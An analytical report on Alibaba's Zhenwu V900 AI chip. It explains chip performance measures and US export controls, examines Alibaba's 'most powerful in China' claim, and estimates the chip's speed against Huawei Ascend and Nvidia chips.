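# Alibaba's Zhenwu V900 AI chip compared with Huawei and Nvidia chips in 2026

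## AI chips, how their power is measured, and the US export controls

The Zhenwu V900 is an artificial intelligence (AI) processor that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, unveiled on 22 September 2026. Mass production is due in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China but gave no figure for its computing speed, so checking the claim requires other numbers.

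Alibaba's chip-design unit, T-Head (Pingtouge in Chinese), designs the Zhenwu line. China Daily (2026) reported that more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips had shipped by May 2026. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, designs the rival Ascend line and has the largest share of China's AI chip market among domestic designers. Nvidia, an American company, leads the world market. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, when Huawei produced about 800,000.

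### Training and inference

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training is the long process of setting those weights, and for a leading model it uses tens of thousands of chips at once. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which an AI chip does with thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel.

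The arithmetic units need a constant supply of data. On most leading chips, it comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of several stacked memory dies (slices of silicon). The stack sits right beside the processor, and thousands of tiny wires connect the two.

Inference has two stages, which strain different parts of the chip. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together. Each weight it fetches from memory is used for many tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens this stage to training. In the second stage, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to fetch the weights again, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text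 so far. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for much of decode while data is fetched from memory (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

As a rough example, suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes (GB) and the chip can read 4 terabytes (TB), or 4,000 GB, a second. Reading the weights once for each token takes a fortieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. At 1.6 TB a second, the limit falls to 16. Operators can increase total output by using each read of the weights to serve many users. But each conversation still needs its own cache, which can grow larger than the weights when the conversation is long.

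### Four measures of a chip

Four figures describe most of what an AI chip can do. The examples in the table are Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend 950DT, a version of Huawei's 2026 flagship.

| Measure | Meaning | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | Arithmetic operations a second, at a stated number format, with every unit busy | 1 PFLOPS at FP8, 2 PFLOPS at FP4 |
| Memory capacity | How much data the chip's own memory holds | 144 GB |
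| Memory bandwidth | How much data the chip can read from that memory each second | 4 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | How much data the chip can exchange with other chips each second | 1 TB/s one way, 2 TB/s both ways |

One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, and one TFLOPS is a trillion. The number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number: 16 in BF16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. With fewer bits, each number is less precise but each calculation takes less work, and halving the bits typically doubles the quoted speed.

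Comparing chip speeds measured in different number formats can be misleading. At FP8, Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS, about half the 1.98 PFLOPS of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The two look equal if the Ascend's FP4 speed of 2 PFLOPS is compared with the H100's FP8 speed.

Interconnect figures can also mislead, because a link carries data in both directions and companies differ in what they count. Nvidia advertises 1.8 TB/s for each chip of its Blackwell generation, which is 0.9 TB/s in each direction. The usual figure for Huawei's older Ascend 910C is 0.4 TB/s, counted in one direction only. Measured the same way, the Nvidia chip has 2.25 times the bandwidth of the Huawei chip, rather than the 4.5 times implied by the published figures.

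Peak speed also depends on memory bandwidth for its usefulness. Engineers express the relation in what they call the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is peak speed, B is memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the chip performs per byte fetched. At FP8, the 950DT must perform 250 operations per byte to reach peak speed. Decoding for one user takes about two per byte (one multiplication and one addition for each one-byte weight), so the chip would run at under 1% of its peak. The 950PR is the same processor with slower memory (1.6 TB/s), so it needs 625 operations per byte. Huawei markets it for prefill, which can supply that many, though decode mostly cannot.

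### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

US export law needs a single number that chip designers cannot shift by changing the number format. Total processing performance (TPP) is that number, and its definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau is the Commerce Department's export-control office. In simplified form:

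TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per number

The official TPP formula takes the number of multiply-and-add steps and doubles it, because each step counts as two operations on datasheets. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. TPP uses only the speed on dense data, even though some chips can run faster on sparse data, which contains many zeros.

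The H20 is a chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market. Its commonly quoted speed is 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. At 8 bits the speed doubles to 296 TFLOPS, so the TPP is the same. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, nearly seven times as high. Under the 2023 rule, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China. A lower band began at 2,400 for chips that also exceeded a limit on performance per square millimetre of silicon, and the rule could cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. Nvidia deliberately kept the H20 just below 2,400. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes Nvidia and its rival AMD as calibrating chips to fall just below the thresholds.

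TPP does not account for memory. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but Nvidia gave it fast HBM and tuned it for inference, so it performs better at decode than its TPP suggests.

Analysts often add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, so an Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100. For chips that lack FP8, it compares 16-bit speeds. Like TPP, the measure leaves out memory, and it also leaves out software. Epoch AI cites a test in which identical Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. An H100-equivalent is best read as an estimate of what a chip could do with good software and enough memory.

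### Supernodes and clusters

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so operators split them across several chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. A supernode is a group of chips joined by a network so fast that they work much like one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in a rack. Huawei calls its supernodes SuperPoDs, and Alibaba built a 128-chip supernode server around the M890, the V900's predecessor, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. A cluster connects many supernodes or servers over an ordinary data-centre network, which is far slower. Each chip in a Blackwell-generation NVL72 can send 900 GB a second to the others in its rack, but only 100 GB a second beyond it.

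A big enough supernode can partly make up for weak chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) analyses the best-known case, a Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910Cs. Each chip is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell, so together they match roughly 128 Blackwells, while Nvidia's rack holds 72. The Huawei system reaches 300 PFLOPS at BF16, almost double the Nvidia figure, but draws about four times the power. Patel and colleagues considered this acceptable in China, where electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce.

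The method gets harder to apply as the group of chips grows. In an NVL72, and in Huawei's 384-chip system, every chip can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's next SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will link up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI argues that a uniform network is impossible at that size, so Huawei has to arrange the chips in layers, and data sent to a distant chip crosses shared links that may be congested. Performance then depends heavily on whether software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Some models suit this layout, particularly those that divide their weights into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, because the experts can be spread over many chips and the messages between them are small. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to determine how well its largest system performs, and adding up the peak speeds of 8,192 chips gives only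 an upper bound.

### What the United States restricts

US controls cover advanced AI chips, HBM and the machines that make advanced chips, all of which China needs. Earlier controls targeted particular Chinese companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export listed goods without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to any firm worldwide that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei.

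Restrictions on China as a whole began in October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The rule applied to Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. The October 2023 rule introduced TPP to cover these versions too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the new limits.

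In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened US export policy. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, including Nvidia's H200. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for the fact that TPP doesn't measure memory.

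The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters or a parent company in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, a small installation by current standards. The rule also affects chip designers, because it leaves contract chip factories fewer ways to rebut the existing presumption that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is a restricted AI chip.

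The US imposed export controls on HBM in December 2024. Patel and colleagues noted a few months later that the ban applied only to HBM sold on its own, so memory already mounted on a permitted chip could still enter China.

The 2022 rule introduced controls on chipmaking machines, and Washington tightened them in 2023 and 2024. They matter most for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The leading maker of these machines, ASML, is Dutch, so the United States negotiated matching controls with the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would apply American equipment controls directly to European companies. Germany, France and three other EU members backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Limits on memory and machines also restrict how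 many AI chips Chinese factories can make, however good the designs are.

The rest of this report tests Alibaba's claim, starting with the company's exact words, because "most powerful" could refer to any of the four measures or to a whole supernode. It then estimates the V900's missing speed figure from the ratios that Alibaba did publish, and uses that estimate to compare the chip with Huawei's Ascend chips, its main rivals for the title, and with the Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers can get. Next, it considers how many V900s Alibaba can get manufactured. The launch's timing, in the week of talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the 5% rise in Alibaba's shares come last because they are evidence more about motives and expectations than about the chip.

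## What Alibaba claimed, and what it left out

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, introduced the Zhenwu V900 at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara conference in Hangzhou. He called it the "most powerful AI chip in China today" and said it had three times the performance of the M890, the Zhenwu chip released in May, as Chan reported in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* (2026).

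Alibaba intends the chip for the much larger models and data centres that Eddie Wu announced in the same speech. The company plans to train models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters and wants Alibaba Cloud to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026).

### The claim in English and in Chinese

T-Head worded the claim differently from the chief executive, calling the V900 the most powerful Chinese AI chip in terms of computing performance (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, Global Times). Alibaba Cloud repeated that version in Chinese on 19 November, calling the chip 目前算力性能最强的中国自研AI芯片, or "currently the Chinese self-developed AI chip with the strongest computing performance". The technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported the statement in *中国最强自研AI芯片来了*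 (2026).

Taken literally, "in China" covers every AI chip running in the country, including Nvidia's. Zhang cites an estimate by Bernstein Research that Nvidia had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, roughly level with Huawei. "Chinese self-developed" excludes foreign chips, so the V900 has to beat only chips from Huawei and smaller domestic designers such as Hygon, Biren, Enflame, MetaX and Moore Threads. The phrase refers to who designed the chip, so a Chinese design made in a foreign factory would still qualify.

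The Chinese wording is also narrower than "powerful", because "computing performance" (算力性能) most naturally means how fast the chip calculates. Even this wording leaves out the number format, which matters because a chip can lead at FP4 while trailing at BF16.

Other accounts from the same two days are more modest. The chip section of Alibaba Cloud's official English press release, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, includes the threefold improvement but not the claim that the V900 is the most powerful. In *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*, the China Science Daily reporter 赵 (2026) used the word 领先 ("leading"), which could describe several chips at once. In *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*, Jessie Wu (2026) of TechNode described the V900 only as the company's most powerful chip to date.

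The English and Chinese versions may differ only because of loose translation. It is fairer to judge Alibaba by the Chinese version, because T-Head and Alibaba Cloud both used it, two months apart. But foreign headlines used the English version, which is much harder to satisfy.

### "Today" and the release date

The V900 wasn't due to go on sale until months after 22 September, so "today" can't refer to chips on the market.

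It could refer to announced chips, which would include rivals' unreleased ones, and Huawei had presented new chips only a week earlier. Or it could refer to working hardware. Alibaba showed a supernode server built around the V900 at the conference, so some V900s presumably exist, but outsiders can't compare them with whatever Huawei has in its laboratories. The word gives Alibaba an advantage only if the V900 counts before its release and its competitors' next chips do not, which means comparing a 2027 product with 2026 ones.

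Alibaba Cloud repeated the claim on 19 November, with "currently" in place of "today", when the chip was still at least six weeks from sale. On an earnings call the same day, Eddie Wu said the V900 would go into large-scale mass production in 2027 and its successor, the J900, in 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正使用自研芯片训练下一款新模型* (2026). He also said Alibaba's Qwen team was already training its next model on T-Head chips, though these were almost certainly not production V900s.

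The first-quarter date is earlier than the one in Alibaba's May roadmap, which had the V900 coming out in the third quarter of 2027, according to the research firm TrendForce and Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip*. The roadmap already listed 216 GB of memory, 1,200 GB/s between chips and three times the M890's performance. Those figures were unchanged in September, so the news about the chip itself was mainly the earlier date and the boast.

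The Taiwanese finance magazine 理財周刊, in *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026), attributed the two-quarter jump to Alibaba's extreme anxiety about China's shortage of computing power. That may be right, but the unchanged figures also fit a simpler explanation, that T-Head had settled the main specifications by May and had left slack in the schedule. Either way, production only starts in the first quarter. Alibaba hasn't said how many chips it will deliver by then, and a few thousand for its own data centres would meet the date without making the V900 widely available.

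### What Alibaba has published

| Feature | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|
| Performance | 3 times the M890, per chip |
| Memory capacity | 216 GB |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,200 GB/s |
| Number formats | FP32 down to FP4 |
| Supernode | More than 1,000 chips |
| Cluster | Up to 500,000 chips |
| Mass production and sale | First quarter of 2027 |

Most of these figures are in Alibaba Cloud's release. The full range of formats comes from T-Head's product page. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026) summarised that page the day after the launch, drawing on a report in The Register. Alibaba Cloud's November statement repeated the cluster size and the sales date but added no specifications.

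The V900's 216 GB of memory can hold 216 billion weights at FP8, which uses one byte per weight. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship model at the time of the launch, has 2.4 trillion weights and would need 12 V900s at FP8, or 6 at FP4. A model with 10 trillion weights would need 47 at FP8. These are minimums because the key-value cache also needs memory.

Alibaba Cloud's release doesn't specify whether the 1,200 GB/s of bandwidth between chips counts one direction or both. If it counts both, each V900 can send only 600 GB/s.

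FP4 is fast, but an FP4 number has only 16 possible bit patterns, too few to cover the range of values in a large model. The MXFP4 format deals with this by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor, which the chip multiplies by every number in the block. Smaller blocks are more accurate but need more memory for scaling factors. According to ChinaTechNews, T-Head reworked the V900's arithmetic units for better precision in FP8 and FP4, and added more choices of block size and scaling factor.

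The M890 already natively supported formats from FP32 down to FP4, as Alibaba (2026) announced in May, although 理財周刊 presented FP8 and FP4 as new additions by T-Head. So the threefold gain need not come from a switch to a lower-precision format. It still could if T-Head measured the V900 at FP4 and the M890 at FP8, because Alibaba has never said what "performance" means here. It might mean peak speed at one format, or an average over several tasks in which the larger memory also helped. 赵 specifies that the ratio applies to a single chip, which rules out a comparison between the new supernode and the old one.

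### The supernode and the cluster

T-Head connects V900s through the ICN Switch, a switching chip it designed itself. According to Jessie Wu, more than 1,000 V900s can work as a single system with unified memory addressing, which means that every location in every chip's memory has a unique address across the system. A chip can then read another chip's memory much as it reads its own, without software on both sides packing the data into messages and unpacking it.

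A thousand V900s have 216 TB of memory, while the M890 server's 128 chips have 144 GB each, or about 18 TB in total. The difference matters most for training, which takes far more memory than inference because the system has to store corrections and running averages alongside the weights. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 10 trillion weights needs 160 TB. That would fit in one V900 supernode, with some room left for intermediate results, but would take nine M890 servers. In practice, Alibaba would spread the training of such a model over many supernodes to finish sooner.

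It is harder to judge how well the chips can communicate. 赵 reports that the ICN Switch links a thousand chips at full bandwidth, so each could use its whole 1,200 GB/s at any time. In May, Alibaba promised congestion-free traffic only within groups of 64 chips, using the first version of the switch. Going from 64 to over 1,000 is a big step, and Alibaba Cloud's release doesn't describe how the switches are arranged. The M890 version of the supernode already runs models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Qwen3.8 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is some evidence that T-Head can build working supernodes.

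Chinese reports give 500,000 chips as the most that a single cluster can grow to over Alibaba Cloud's new data-centre network, which would be up to about 500 supernodes. This is a design limit, and Alibaba has not announced a cluster of that size. Alibaba Cloud's English release mentions a "supernode cluster" of up to 500,000 cards, which is easy to misread as one enormous supernode.

Alibaba Cloud's release also describes a new network called HPN 8.0 Pro, with more than 130,000 ports that each carry 800 gigabits (100 GB) a second. If this is the network Alibaba intends for the V900, and 500,000 chips shared the ports evenly, each chip would get about 26 GB/s. That is less than a twentieth of its bandwidth inside the supernode, even if the 1,200 GB/s figure counts both directions.

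理財周刊 gives an example of why the headline chip count can mislead. A well-tuned cluster of 300,000 chips that uses 60% of its computing power does more work than a cluster of 500,000 that uses 30% because its chips spend so long waiting for data. The smaller cluster does the work of 180,000 fully busy chips, and the larger one does the work of 150,000.

### What is missing

Two days after the launch, 理財周刊 reported that Alibaba had not disclosed the chip's speed in any number format, its memory bandwidth, its manufacturing process, the foundry (the factory that makes it), its power draw or any outside test results.

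Without the V900's memory bandwidth, outsiders can't work out how quickly it will generate text, because its 216 GB capacity doesn't show how fast the memory is. With a model whose weights filled all 216 GB, a single user would get at most about 7 tokens a second if the V900 had the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, and about 18 if it had that of the 950DT. Alibaba expects the V900 to reduce inference costs significantly, but outsiders can't check that without the bandwidth.

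The manufacturing process would help explain how T-Head tripled the performance. A designer can make a chip faster by moving to a process with smaller, more efficient transistors, or by using more silicon, for instance by joining several dies in one package. The difference matters a lot to a country short of advanced factories. If a V900 took three times the silicon of an M890, a factory at full capacity would make a third as many chips, with the same total computing power.

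How many V900s Alibaba can get depends partly on which foundry makes them. US controls largely prevent Chinese companies from using TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer. ChinaTechNews, citing Bloomberg, reports that it is unclear whether Alibaba works with TSMC's Chinese rival SMIC, which is short of capacity.

Without the power draw, a buyer can't estimate running costs or how many V900s a data centre can supply with electricity. Before cooling, 500,000 chips would need 250 megawatts at 500 watts each, or 750 megawatts at 1,500 watts each. This omission matters less for Alibaba's claim than the others do, because a chip that draws a lot of power can still be the fastest.

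The lack of outside tests is understandable for a chip that isn't on sale, but it leaves unclear how much of the peak speed customers will get. Alibaba showed in May how much software can matter, when one of its Qwen models spent 35 hours rewriting a kernel (a small program for one type of calculation) for the M890. The new version ran ten times as fast as the official one from T-Head, the chip maker, which suggests that T-Head's software had left much of the chip's speed unused, at least for that calculation.

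Peak speed is the most serious omission, because the Chinese version of the claim depends on it. Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, noted that Alibaba did not give even a theoretical figure. Alibaba could supply one without running tests, because peak speed can be calculated from the number of arithmetic units, the operations each performs per clock cycle and the clock rate. T-Head must know the design well enough to do this, even if the final clock rate might still change slightly before production. Huawei publishes such figures for chips not yet on sale.

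As 理財周刊 argued, the "three times" figure for the V900 cannot by itself show that the chip beats Huawei's. But Alibaba also said the M890 has three times the performance of the Zhenwu 810E, and TrendForce cites a report that the 810E performs about as well as Nvidia's H20, whose speed is public.

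## Estimating the V900's speed from Alibaba's own ratios

Taken at face value, the published ratios make the V900 nine times as fast as Nvidia's H20. With the commonly quoted speeds for the H20, the chain works out like this:

| Chip | Link to the chip above | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | (starting point) | 0.148 PFLOPS | 0.296 PFLOPS |
| Zhenwu 810E | "Comparable" | 0.15 | 0.30 |
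| Zhenwu M890 | 3 times | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Zhenwu V900 | 3 times | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The H20's speed of 148 TFLOPS is the most reliable number in this estimate, because it puts the chip just under the US export limit, as Nvidia intended. The steps that build on it are less reliable.

### What "comparable to the H20" meant

The 810E has 96 GB of HBM2e, an older generation of HBM, and exchanges data with other chips at 700 GB/s. T-Head announced it in January 2026, but a roadmap in Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* dates it to the second quarter of 2024. The public first saw it in September 2025, under the name PPU (parallel processing unit), when the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a data centre in Qinghai province. Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) identifies the PPU as the 810E.

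CCTV showed a table comparing the PPU with Nvidia's A800 and H20. The PPU beat the A800 on memory (96 GB against 80) and interconnect bandwidth (700 GB/s against 400), according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025). It matched the H20's memory capacity and came close to its interconnect bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20 in state-backed benchmark demo* pointed out that the broadcast gave no test method or raw results. TechNode's report on the January launch, *Alibaba’s T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026), attributed the H20 comparison to industry insiders.

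This ranking, with the PPU ahead of the A800 but level with the H20, is possible if it compares memory and interconnect, where the H20 is better than the A800. It can't be based on arithmetic speed, because a chip that beat the A800 at arithmetic would be far ahead of the H20. The A800 is an A100 with slower links, and *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) lists the A100's 16-bit peak as 312 TFLOPS, more than twice the H20's 148.

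Decode speed, which depends on memory bandwidth, is not a likely meaning either. The H20 has a bandwidth of about 4 TB/s. The A100 uses the same type of memory as the 810E and has 2 TB/s for its 80 GB. At the same bandwidth per gigabyte, the 810E would have 2.4 TB/s, about 60% of the H20's.

The CCTV table also suggests how Alibaba counts interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia's 400 GB/s for the A800 covers both directions. If the table used the same measure throughout, T-Head's 700 GB/s does too, and the V900's 1,200 GB/s probably means 600 GB/s each way.

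### Better figures for the 810E and the M890

Telecoms operator China Unicom's Qinghai data centre gives a more reliable starting figure for the chain of ratios. TrendForce reported that Alibaba Cloud signed a contract there for 1,024 servers with 16,384 T-Head chips and a total of 1,945 PFLOPS. That is 119 TFLOPS per chip.

The report doesn't give the number format, but 16 bits is much more likely than 8. If 119 TFLOPS were the 810E's 8-bit speed, its 16-bit speed would be only about 60 TFLOPS, a fifth of an A100's. At 16 bits, the 810E has 80% of the H20's speed, so the two chips are roughly comparable at arithmetic, though the people who compared them were probably looking at something else.

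The Standard's *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips* gives a higher total of 3,579 PFLOPS for the whole site, which had nearly 23,000 chips, about 72% of them from T-Head. Tom's Hardware gives the same total in a passage that could be read as covering Alibaba's chips alone, which would make each one about 218 TFLOPS. Subtracting Alibaba's share from the site total leaves roughly 250 TFLOPS for each chip from the other suppliers, which include MetaX and Biren. If all the suppliers used the same number format, the 810E was slow at arithmetic even compared with other Chinese chips.

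The M890 followed in May 2026, with 144 GB of memory and 800 GB/s between chips. Three times 119 TFLOPS would give it about 0.36 PFLOPS at 16 bits. The only published speed is higher, at 0.6 PFLOPS in FP16, a 16-bit format that AI chips usually run at the same speed as BF16. Mujtaba and Peddie, in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*, both give this figure, but neither says where it comes from.

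Mujtaba also describes the M890 as comparable to the A100 and three times as fast as the H20. These descriptions are inconsistent, since the A100 reaches 0.31 PFLOPS and three times the H20's speed would be 0.44 PFLOPS.

The mismatch may arise because the M890's 0.6 PFLOPS is a sparse speed. Nvidia also advertises a sparse speed for the A100, 624 TFLOPS, so the two chips would be comparable. The M890's dense speed would then be about 0.3 PFLOPS, or 2.5 times the 810E's 119 TFLOPS, which is close to the advertised three times. If 0.6 PFLOPS is instead a dense speed, the M890 is five times as fast as the 810E and T-Head undersold the chip, which would be unusual in a product launch. The lower speed seems more likely, but the 0.6 PFLOPS figure is unsourced, and treating it as a sparse speed is a guess.

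Either way, the M890 is well short of Nvidia's H100, since 0.6 PFLOPS is about 60% of an H100's dense 16-bit speed and 0.3 PFLOPS is about 30%. Alibaba nevertheless positions the chip against the H100 generation, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens*.

### If a ratio hides a change of number format

If T-Head got "three times" by comparing the M890's speed at FP8 with the 810E's at BF16, an estimate based on the H20's 148 TFLOPS at BF16 would put the M890 at 0.44 PFLOPS at FP8 instead of 0.89, and the V900 at 1.3 instead of 2.7. Comparing the V900's speed at FP4 with the M890's at FP8 would also halve the V900 estimate.

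A switch between number formats would be most natural in the first step, from the 810E to the M890. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* for the 810E describe its 8-bit work as INT8, a whole-number format, and also list BF16. The M890 added native FP8 and FP4, which gave T-Head faster modes to advertise.

But the M890's published speed is evidence against this. If T-Head had switched formats, the M890 would be only 1.5 times as fast as the 810E at 16 bits, or about 0.18 PFLOPS. That is well below the A100 and below even the sparse reading of the 0.6 figure. There is no similar check for the V900, but T-Head had less reason to switch formats there because the M890 already supported the same range. Switches at both steps would put the V900 at about 0.27 PFLOPS at BF16, slower than the 2020 A100, which is hard to believe of a chip that a company would call the most powerful in China.

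"Three times" may not refer to peak speed either. The roadmap that Mujtaba gives refers to "overall performance", which could include gains from software. One update to the 810E's software made some operations in large models up to 20% faster and sped up one kind of traffic between servers by 20% to 60%. If the ratio includes gains like these, peak speed rose by less than three times.

The assumption that FP8 is twice as fast as BF16 adds a smaller uncertainty. Huawei lists a 64-chip cabinet of its Ascend 950DT at 31.1 PFLOPS at 16 bits and 58.8 at FP8, which is 1.9 times as fast. If T-Head's chips have the same ratio, the FP8 estimates are about 5% too high.

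### Zhenwu chips in use

Independent tests would settle much of this, but TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* found few benchmarks comparing Alibaba's M890 system with mainstream hardware. Most of the public evidence is about deployment.

By the 810E's launch in January, Alibaba Cloud was already running it in clusters of 10,000 chips, and its customers included the State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng. In April, Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data centre in Guangdong province with 10,000 Zhenwu chips, presumably 810Es because the M890 hadn't launched yet. They expect to expand it to 100,000 chips. Quartz (2026) reported that the centre can handle models with hundreds of billions of parameters. By September, 赵 put the whole Zhenwu line's business customers at more than 650, up from about 400 in January.

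Alibaba Cloud's software notes warn that running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at BF16 on one 810E server may leave too little memory for the key-value cache, and they recommend an 8-bit version. At BF16 the weights take about 1,340 GB of the 1,536 GB in a 16-chip server, which leaves under 200 GB for all the users' conversations. The notes also list faults, including random hangs when several servers work together.

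The M890 can run much larger models. In August, Alibaba Cloud began renting out groups of 64 M890s from Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 were already serving users on them, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026). The 810E had been directly linked in groups of at most 16. Alibaba says each group of 64 M890s can handle models of up to 10 trillion parameters. The group has 9,216 GB of memory, but 10 trillion weights at FP8 would need 10,000 GB, so a model that size would fit only at a lower precision such as FP4.

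Qwen3.8-Max takes up only about a quarter of the group's memory at FP8. But serving it commercially is weak evidence of the M890's speed, because a slower chip with the same memory could run the same model and produce fewer tokens per second. Alibaba would have to publish tokens per second per chip and the number of users served at once before anyone could compare the M890 with other chips on this work.

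### The estimated range

The possible starting points give these speeds for the V900:

| Starting point | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 810E at 119 TFLOPS, one change of format | 0.5 PFLOPS | 1.1 PFLOPS |
| H20, one change of format | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| M890 at 0.6 PFLOPS, if that is a sparse speed | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 810E at 119 TFLOPS | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| H20 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| M890 at 0.6 PFLOPS, if that is a dense speed | 1.8 | 3.6 |

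These estimates, which Alibaba has not confirmed, put the V900 between 1.1 and 3.6 PFLOPS at FP8. The best guess is about 2.1 PFLOPS, slightly more than an H100, because it starts from the speed in an actual contract and roughly agrees with the comparison between the M890 and the A100. The 2.7 PFLOPS from the simple chain is also possible, but it depends on a comparison with the H20 that was probably about memory and interconnect.

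If Alibaba published the V900's dense peak speed at FP8, this calculation would be unnecessary. A confirmed dense speed for the M890 would also narrow the range a good deal, because only the last "three times" ratio would remain uncertain.

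## How the V900 compares with Huawei's Ascend chips

The V900, at an estimated 1.1 to 3.6 PFLOPS at FP8, is very probably faster than any chip Huawei sold in 2026. The V900 and the chip Huawei has promised for early 2027 are too close to say which is faster. Whether Alibaba's claim holds therefore depends a good deal on which Ascend chip the V900 is compared with.

### Which Ascend to choose

Huawei's 2026 flagship comes in two versions. The 950PR has been in production since the first quarter, while the 950DT, which has faster memory, has only just arrived. On 17 September, five days before Alibaba's launch, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu told journalists that SuperPoDs built on the 950DT were still in testing. He expected large-scale supply from the end of the year or early 2027, according to the summary in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era*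 (2026).

Huawei said in a press text from the same conference, carried in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), that Ascend 950 supernodes were already in commercial use at scale. Both statements could be true if the supernodes in use contain 950PRs, which Huawei had also planned to sell in SuperPoD servers. The first computing cluster with 950DTs started operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It is a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) project on China's southern coast, meant for foreign customers.

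Alibaba's wording supports comparing the V900 with Huawei's 950s. The company said "today" in September and "currently" in November, and the 950s were the Huawei chips that existed then.

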